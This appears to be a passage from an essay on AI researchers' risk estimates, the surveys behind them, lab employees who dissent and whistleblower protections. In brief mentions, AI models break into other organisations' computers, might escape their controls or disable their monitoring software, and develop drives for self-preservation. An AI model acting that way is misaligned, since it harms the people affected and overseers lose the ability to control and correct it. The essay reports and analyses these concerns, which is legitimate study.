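The 3 percent figure also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used separate categories for existential risk (3.4 percent), alignment and control (4.0), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together these come to 12 percent, more than any single category, although the true total is lower if some answers fell into several categories. Merging other categories would also produce larger totals. For example, nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious, mistaken,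 excessive or uncritical use.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement and that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Her subtitle is nevertheless "Our survey suggests not". The team asked for people's greatest worry, so it can't tell how many were concerned about extinction but more worried about something else.

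O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. That fits the list of worries, but 51 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so some respondents may have meant something much less dramatic than superintelligence.

A looser definition of catastrophe produces much higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The panel also included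 policy advisers and governance specialists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Small changes of wording alone can apparently double the median answer. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some people how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The median answer was 5 percent to the first question and 10 percent to the second, even though the second possibility is part of the first and so cannot be more likely. Because different people answered the two questions, they may not have contradicted themselves individually. AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasises that all four of its questions about extinction or similar outcomes had medians of at least 5 percent, which is a fair defence of "at least 5 percent" despite the effect of wording.

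A larger problem is that the answers about timing seem inconsistent. In 2024 the respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and quoting only one of the dates leaves out most of the uncertainty.

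The rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024 probably overstates how much opinion changed. People favour round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share answering 10 or above passes half. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51 percent for three versions of the question combined. The mean rose by only about two points.

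Concern was already at this level in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers AI Impacts' survey from that year, reports a median probability of 5 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction. Half the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, so some of the concern must have had other grounds.

### Who answers and who does not

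The people who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who do not. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme example, an audience at Harvard that came to hear about existential risk from AI and answered a version of AI Impacts' question beforehand. The audience's median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median in 2023.

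Nobody knows how strong this effect is among AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything. If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the published figures are too high. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she rarely answers such emails from strangers, and she suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have had different priorities.

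AI Impacts checked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups it could identify in advance, but it could not check the opinions of people who never replied. If nonrespondents in 2024 were half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 27 percent instead of 51, which is still thousands of researchers but not a majority.

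The UCL survey has the same weakness. Its 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and Grace has criticised it for a response of only about 4 percent, compared with 15 percent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The UCL sample is larger, but a large sample of volunteers can still be unrepresentative.

Neither survey provides much evidence about frontier labs. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably has too few respondents from them, because these companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. In the UCL survey, 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Hubinger's colleagues could therefore be far more worried than the median researcher without either survey showing it.

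Both surveys also date from 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* reported that warnings from people who already feared an AI takeover had become far more urgent within weeks. We don't know whether other researchers have also become more worried.

A more recent poll by the publication Cybernews is too small to answer this. It questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. All the respondents had written or contributed to papers on AI, but Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* notes that preprints counted. Even a random sample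 of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The questions also differed from those AI Impacts asked, so the poll can't show a trend.

### Whether to ask researchers for forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues make the more basic objection that AI Impacts' method treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They say that asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leaves respondents no room to frame the risk differently. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

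This criticism is right about expertise, since being skilled at building AI doesn't make someone skilled at forecasting its effects. Readers also can't tell from a single number whether a respondent has studied the question for years or thought about it for 30 seconds.

It is less convincing about the diversity of opinion. AI Impacts' figures show wide disagreement. In 2024, about half the respondents gave a probability below 10 percent and about a quarter gave at least 25 percent. Many respondents were also both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which the UCL team admires, did not ask for probabilities but found a similar mixture, with about 41 percent seeing both high risks and high benefits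 in AI.

The UCL team also praises a survey of 475 AAAI members because it asked scientists to reflect on their own field. One of its main findings, that 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, is also a forecast, though it is closer to what the respondents study.

Grace told Scientific American that people should know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), she and her co-authors treat the answers as evidence to combine with other sources. Such surveys seem worth continuing, because governments have to act on somebody's guesses about AI, and people who build the technology know at least some of what matters. Even if the answers are poor forecasts, they are a useful record of opinion. They show that more than a fringe of researchers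 takes extinction seriously, but that experts do not agree it is coming.

Some critics suspect bias because AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues disagree among themselves. The funding is a reason to read the published survey questions carefully. The UCL researchers also have a preference, since they present their result as a "corrective" to the focus on long-term risks.

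Probabilities are also weak evidence of what researchers want done. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of development would make people most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Researchers agreed more about safety research. In 2016, 47 percent of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, as did 68 percent in a separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In 2024, 72 percent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research.

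### Two clusters of opinion

Field asked his respondents how much they agreed with nine statements and found that the answers formed two clusters. In the first, respondents see AI as a controllable tool. Those who think future AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think that we can always switch it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and they would like AGI sooner. In the second, respondents see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. Those who expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tend to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

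These are tendencies rather than two separate camps. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. That position is reasonable, because someone can think newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

Field also asked about four AI safety concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. According to the paper's summary, only 21 percent had heard of it. But in the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little.

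### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

The respondents who knew least about these concepts were also the least worried. Scalable oversight, for example, means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field plausibly concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

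But the relationship is weak, and the causation could run the other way. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People who find the first few arguments unconvincing are unlikely to go on to learn the technical vocabulary. The safety researchers, who both knew the terms and worried most, may also have produced part of the correlation. Their average scores for the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

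People may also know an idea without knowing its name. Few respondents knew instrumental convergence well, but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. When the 2021 survey described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, trustworthy and obedient to their operators' intentions, machine-learning researchers reported moderate familiarity with it on average.

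The design of Field's survey favours his explanation. He took the safety concepts from reviews of the safety literature and did not test whether safety researchers knew the best objections to that literature. He begins by comparing scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science, although he also warns against undue alarm. He also tested knowledge of ordinary machine learning, and the most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others. A sceptic could argue, on equally thin evidence, that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work.

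The survey also tested the explanation more directly by having each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no clear effect on opinions. Five minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration studied the subject for far longer and hardly changed their views either. Unfamiliarity probably explains why some researchers have no opinion about extinction, or a casual one, but it does not explain the views of well-informed sceptics such as LeCun.

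### Whether AI researchers hide their views

Clark and colleagues surveyed psychology professors about self-censorship, but there is no good survey of AI researchers on the subject. So claims that AI researchers secretly fear AI, or secretly think the fears are nonsense, rest mostly on testimony.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI says that machine-learning researchers who become worried about AGI seldom tell their peers, because the subject sounds like science fiction and colleagues may take their concern as an attack on the field. He says news of each change of mind therefore spreads slowly. Bensinger knows many people in AI safety, but he also wants more researchers to speak up, and he gives no figures. Someone with experience at a large technology company replied that people there had no opinion to hide, because they were so absorbed in everyday technical problems that they had no time or incentive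 to form a view of the distant future.

Coxon similarly said that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The non-profit Palisade Research has since published video interviews with 12 current and former lab employees, several of whom said much the same. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative, since it approached people through its own contacts and those who agreed mostly had something to say. The interviewees spoke under their own names, so the interviews are poor evidence that worried employees have to stay silent.

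The anonymous surveys provide a little indirect evidence. Newspapers treated Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent as startling, yet half of AI Impacts' respondents had given a number at least that high two years earlier. The survey's question would tend to produce higher estimates, because it had no ten-year limit and included permanent disempowerment. Still, many researchers evidently hold opinions that would surprise the public but rarely mention them, perhaps because they are afraid to or because nobody has asked.

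There is even less evidence about private doubters. An employee on an alignment team who thinks the danger is negligible has reason to keep quiet, since her job depends on the problem being real. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, so such opinions exist in industry. But most of those companies are not frontier labs, and the UCL team did not ask whether respondents had trouble saying so at work.

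Researchers could measure concealment with a list experiment, which social scientists use to study sensitive opinions. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI will probably never threaten human survival". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 40 percent must accept the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer. If only 25 percent say so when colleagues can hear them, roughly 15 percent are hiding their view. Even 1,500 participants would typically leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a single safety team is far too small, but several labs could survey their staff together and let outsiders run the experiment.

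## Employees who disagree with their AI company

A list experiment could estimate how many people at a lab hide their opinions, but it couldn't show what happens to those who speak up. The evidence on that comes from a few public cases since 2020, in which the employee and the company often give different accounts.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Gebru was one of two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team. In a paper, she, Bender and others argued that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices in their training text and produce fluent language without understanding it. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She asked who had reviewed it and how, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent an email telling colleagues in an internal group that their work on the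 company's diversity documents made no difference. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, because the email was not what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said Timnit Gebru had submitted the paper a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The complaint about missing research is an ordinary scientific objection, but Google does poorly when Martin's test for a double standard is applied to its complaint about the deadline. Nicolas Le Roux, who had also put papers through Google's review, said the company had checked his for confidential material but never for the quality of the literature review.

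About 2,700 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that Gebru had left unhappily. In February 2021 the company promised new procedures for sensitive departures and fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been looking for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

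Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to handle AGI responsibly. The company asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise it. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement had no end date, that people who signed could not mention it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected that to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

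Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and carried his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, the threat alone could keep people quiet, so the silence of former employees before 2024 was poor evidence that they were content.

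In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate by withholding benefits that people have earned.
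2. They will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed, and the information disclosed might help a rival or a criminal. The letter partly met this objection by stating that people should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline.

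The four principles would protect dissenters from punishment and ensure they are heard, but a company could follow all four without giving a reasoned reply to any objection.

### Resignations and a staff letter in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It Is Still Intensifying* (2026) quotes his warning that "the world is in peril". His public letter described pressure to set aside what matters most, but it also spoke of crises other than AI and did not name a decision that Anthropic had got wrong. An objection that general is hard for a company to answer. Alex Turner had a much more specific reason for leaving Google DeepMind, which had signed a deal with the Pentagon that he thought permitted "killer drones".

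In July, lab employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,300 had signed it by September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. The signatories asked for tools to slow the automated development of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training, which Nolan attributes partly to staff concern. The companies would probably have paused something even without the letter, because their models had just broken into other organisations' computers. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best released one.

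Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he had spent more than two years at OpenAI but only four months at Anthropic, and he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He complained that a company under pressure to race will eventually cut corners, and that fear of OpenAI and China, which he sometimes found excessive, helps to justify carrying on. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he did not call the safety work fake but considered it inadequate given the pressure, and that he thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

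According to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), he also told NBC that he did not try to change Anthropic from within because people who stay end up perpetuating the race. He did not accuse Amodei of bad faith. He said even a well-meaning company will take shortcuts if doing the work safely takes ten years and competition allows only two.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company replied at first. Anthropic then told CNN that it had always been open about unprecedented risks, that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry, and that the world would benefit from a legal and verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together. Anthropic thus agreed with Coxon that the race is a problem but didn't explain why it should stay in it. Amodei's essay, published four days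 after the resignation, is closer to a reply because he argues that competitive pressure never justifies letting capabilities outrun alignment. He may have been preparing the essay before Coxon left.

Two departures from Google DeepMind became public the following week. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on AGI safety, said humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophe. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) presented him as the latest in a series. Josh Engels had left three weeks earlier for METR. According to The Free Press Journal, he saw a serious risk that current systems are not aligned well enough to improve themselves safely. His claim is narrower than Chughtai's, and METR is a good place to test it. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, backed a slower pace at about the same time, so the company's leadership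 did not publicly contradict either man on the main point.

### Agreeing with Coxon and staying

Hubinger posted that he agreed with Coxon while still leading alignment science at Anthropic, but added that he believed the company was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there working on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

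Infobae observes that the man who left and the man who stayed agree on the problem and differ only on whether anyone inside the company can slow development. Outsiders can't tell which of them is right. It would help to know of a training run or release that Anthropic delayed because its own alignment researchers objected, and how much the delay cost.

Other employees soon spoke under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would kill everyone. All four people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter while working at OpenAI had done so anonymously. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes the campaigner Connor Leahy as saying that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too extreme. Asch's experiments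 suggest that one open dissenter makes it easier for others to speak. However, the attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed many of these people, so Coxon may have affected when they spoke more than whether they did.

The same report describes what happened in private. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. Six people at various companies said that some staff were urging top executives to pause. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Companies also feared that agreeing to pause together might break antitrust law, an obstacle that staff cannot remove by persuading their managers.

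### Lab staff who doubt the extinction claims

The BBC interviewed several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and were sceptical of the warnings. The Albanian outlet Mesazhi, which retold the BBC's report, said some had reacted with "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

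Fraser's objection is sound, but it does not contradict Hubinger, who claimed a probability of more than 10 percent, not inevitability. The request for detail is harder to dismiss, because Coxon had mentioned biological weapons without explaining how AI agents would make and use them. A public explanation might be dangerous, but a lab could let a sceptical colleague with the right expertise examine the scenario in private.

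Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs an AI safety company, is less skeptical than the headline suggests. He partly attributed the mockery to the idea being old, since lab employees "did not wake up last week" thinking that AI would kill everyone. He said experts have more nuanced views than the public debate suggests and worry about concrete problems, such as users getting around a model's safety restrictions.

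None of the doubters said that an employer had punished them. They had less to fear, because an employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated gives the company no reason to stop building. Her position would be more awkward on an alignment team, but elsewhere in the company she could disagree with her colleagues about the danger and still be happy with the work. Coxon, by contrast, objected to the work while agreeing with colleagues about the danger.

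### Who lost something and who got an answer

| Case | Punishment | Hearing | Reasoned reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | Lost her job; Google says she resigned | Internal review, with reviewers she could not identify | Dean's criticisms, in public, after she had left | New procedures for departures |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Threatened loss of shares, later withdrawn | Wide press coverage | OpenAI admitted the terms were wrong | OpenAI dropped the terms |
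| Sharma, 2026 | None reported | Press coverage | Little specific to answer | None known |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | None reported | Executives and press | Partial | Temporary pauses, partly for other reasons |
| Coxon, 2026 | None reported; gave up unvested shares | More than 100 million views | General statement, then Amodei's essay | Amodei called for a slower pace |
| Hubinger, 2026 | None reported | Worldwide press | No public reply to his remark about the missing plan | None known |
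| Chughtai and Engels, 2026 | None reported | Press coverage | None reported | None known |
| Sceptics in the BBC report, 2026 | None reported | Press coverage | Little | None known |

The clearest change came after Kokotajlo objected to a contract that OpenAI could amend in a week and could hardly defend once people had read it. Objections to the pace of the whole industry got far more attention, but fewer changes can be traced to them.

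Companies also seem to have become more tolerant since 2020, but Hubinger's dissent was easier to tolerate than Gebru's. Gebru criticised the kind of product Google was building when Google did not want to hear it. Hubinger said something that Anthropic itself tells investors. The company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). A better test of tolerance would be an employee who says publicly, the week before a launch, that the model is unsafe to sell.

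Coxon faced attacks from strangers. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, reported that they made false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and spread an unsupported story that he was a Democratic operative. An employer can't prevent such attacks, but it can correct false statements about someone's employment.

### How a formal channel works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a procedure for experts who think their own agency is making a mistake. An employee can submit what the NRC calls a differing professional opinion without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

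1. The employee first discusses the disagreement with her supervisor. If that fails, she submits a written statement of the prevailing view, her own view, and what could happen if the agency ignores hers.
2. A programme manager checks that the submission qualifies and passes it to a senior official, usually the head of the office concerned.
3. The official appoints a small panel of people who did not help to form the disputed view. The employee proposes candidates, and one of them normally joins the panel.
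4. The panel agrees with her on a summary of her concerns, interviews people, reads the documents and writes a report with recommendations.
5. The official issues a written decision with reasons.
6. If she disagrees, she can appeal to a higher official, normally the agency's executive director for operations, whose decision is final.
7. The agency tracks any promised action and can publish the file if she agrees. Its rules forbid retaliation throughout.

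The agency has a separate process for staff who refuse to approve a document. They attach their reasons, and the responsible manager has to respond in writing before signing the document.

Dissent at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had mixed results. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that newly discovered earthquake faults meant the plant no longer complied with its licence. A panel examined his case and the agency rejected it, then rejected his appeal in 2014, but outsiders could read and criticise its reply. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, waited much longer for an answer. He raised concerns about cracked steam generator tubes in the early 1990s, and the agency's independent advisory committee did not report until 2001, when it found that some of his concerns had merit.

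In surveys for the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), many employees doubted that the agency's process for differing opinions was effective or worried that using it would harm their careers. In 2016 seven NRC engineers reported a fault in the electrical systems of nearly every American reactor through a petition meant for the public. A year later, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the agency fell short of the safety culture it demanded of plant owners. Nobody has shown that differing opinions made reactors safer overall, and this would be hard to show because the agency might have corrected the same errors anyway.

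### What the labs have published

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, lets staff report concerns anonymously and forbids retaliation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month set up an anonymous way to report breaches of the scaling policy, with a route to the board if the report concerned the officer in charge. Anthropic also said in it that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clauses exist.

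These commitments cover much of what the "Right to Warn" letter asked for. But an employee who thinks the scaling policy itself is too weak, or too strict, has no breach to report. Coxon had seen no compromise on safety, so he would have had nothing to report. Neither document gives an objector what the NRC process does: a panel that includes someone she proposed, a written decision with reasons, and an appeal.

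A lab could adopt that process with modest changes. Four months is too long when models change every few weeks, so objections to a release would need a panel within days. Someone outside the company should hear appeals, since the employee is often disputing the chief executive's decision. Summaries could omit details that would help an attacker. The process should also be open to sceptics who think a safety measure is useless and delays a valuable product.

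### What the law protects

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss people for almost any reason the law does not forbid, and ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking. The "Right to Warn" letter objected that these laws leave employees unprotected when they warn about the many AI risks that no law yet covers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest models. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a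 catastrophic risk. Under the act, this means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors in any job who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and they could not sign these rights away.

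| | Report of lawbreaking | Report of a specific danger | Expert judgement that the danger is greater than the company thinks | Expert judgement that the danger is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaches of the act | Yes, for safety staff | Only if it amounts to a specific danger | No |
| Federal bill | Breaches of federal law related to AI | Yes | Only if it amounts to a specific danger | No |
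| NRC process | Not its purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon for his thread. He trained models rather than assessing their risks, he posted publicly, and he described a danger he expected in the future. Hubinger's job is closer to the kind the act covers, but he also posted on X. He would have had a much stronger claim to protection if he had told a senior manager that a particular model was likely to escape its controls.

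The law reasonably concentrates on danger, since a court can't decide every scientific argument in a company, and the public is rarely at risk when a sceptic loses one. But this leaves sceptics on safety teams entirely dependent on their employer's tolerance, along with employees who warn of danger but whose reasons are too general to establish a specific one.

### Cases that never become public

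Suppose employees at two labs each raise 100 serious objections. The first lab settles 90 of them, and five of the remaining 10 reach the press. The second settles only 20, but its staff are so afraid that just one of the other 80 becomes public. The first lab has more public disputes, although it treats its staff far better. So we can't infer from the number of public cases which company is more tolerant. Departing staff had rarely criticized Anthropic in public before 2026, which could be because the company listened to them or because they stayed silent.

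Employees who speak publicly also differ from those who don't. Coxon was 27, could afford to give up his unvested shares and had friends willing to help spread a thread he had drafted with one of them. Someone with a mortgage, or a visa that depends on her job, may share his opinion but stay quiet. Speaking out can also bring rewards. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups, while accepting that these do not invalidate the warnings. An employee who finds the warnings silly and stays at her lab has no resignation to announce, so she will seldom make the news unless a journalist asks her.

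The views of people who did not speak publicly are known only through others. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Both accounts may be accurate, but worried people tend to know other worried people. Anthropic disputes the broader charge that it has abandoned its founding principles and says it remains true to its aim of putting safety at the centre.

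Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many internal objections they receive in each direction, how many they uphold and how long they take to reply. SB 53 will add a little, because it requires the attorney general to publish anonymized summaries of employees' reports starting in 2027. Those summaries will not include disputes that companies settled internally or objections that employees were afraid to raise.

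## How to answer outside critics

Outside critics have no job at the lab that it could protect, and no procedure entitles them to a written decision. Whether they get a reasoned reply depends mostly on how the people they criticise choose to argue. Philosophers, economists and bloggers have proposed rules for arguing well, and several of these rules are popular in AI safety. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist movement, which claims to help people think clearly and debate openly, as Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

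### Describing the other side's view

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the best-known rules in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). He credited them to Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who studied how debates turn into fights. They tell a critic to take these steps in order:

1. Restate the opponent's position so clearly and fairly that he wishes he had put it that way himself.
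2. List the points of agreement, especially any that most people would not share.
3. Mention anything learned from him.
4. Only then begin to criticise.

Restating an opponent's view exposes misunderstandings early, and Dennett thought that an opponent who feels understood will listen better to the criticism. He also admitted that he struggled to follow the rules and that some opponents don't deserve the effort. The rules can obscure an urgent objection. Someone who thinks a company is about to release a dangerous model shouldn't have to begin by saying what he has learned from the company.

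Steelmanning means stating the strongest version of an opponent's argument before replying to it. It keeps a writer from winning only because the argument was badly worded, and it may turn up a good reason that nobody on the other side had thought of. But the steelman can replace what the critic meant. Suppose a safety researcher reads Bender's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and turns it into a proposal to spend more on today's systems because that would also make future ones safer. He may find this more persuasive, but Bender didn't say it, and his reply to it won't address her complaint about who counts as an expert. Bensinger argued in a 2022 LessWrong post that steelmanning is a niche tool and that people should first learn to describe what their opponents believe. A writer who offers a steelman can avoid most of the problem by quoting the original next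 to it.

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, which checks how well a person can describe his opponents' views. He answers questions as if he held those views. People who really hold them read his answers alongside genuine ones and try to pick out the impostor. He passes if they do no better than chance. Unlike steelmanning, the test does not depend on his own opinion of how fair he has been. But a good mimic can pass by copying the other side's vocabulary, and someone who understands the argument can fail because he doesn't know the slang.

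People also use the term "ideological Turing test" more loosely. In April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, the podcaster Liron Shapira and the short seller Steven Balik debated whether Yudkowsky's writing was to blame. According to the chapter list in Shapira, *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira passed the ideological Turing test. Balik knew he was listening to Shapira, so this was closer to Rapoport's first rule than to Caplan's test. The two found some common ground, then discussed why Balik calls Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist".

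### Looking for a shared crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning, developed a method called double crux. Each person lists the beliefs their opinion depends on, and the two look for one that both opinions depend on. Suppose one researcher wants to release a model and another does not. The first would change her mind if the model could disable its monitoring software, and the second would change his if it couldn't. They can then stop arguing about the release and test whether the model can disable the software.

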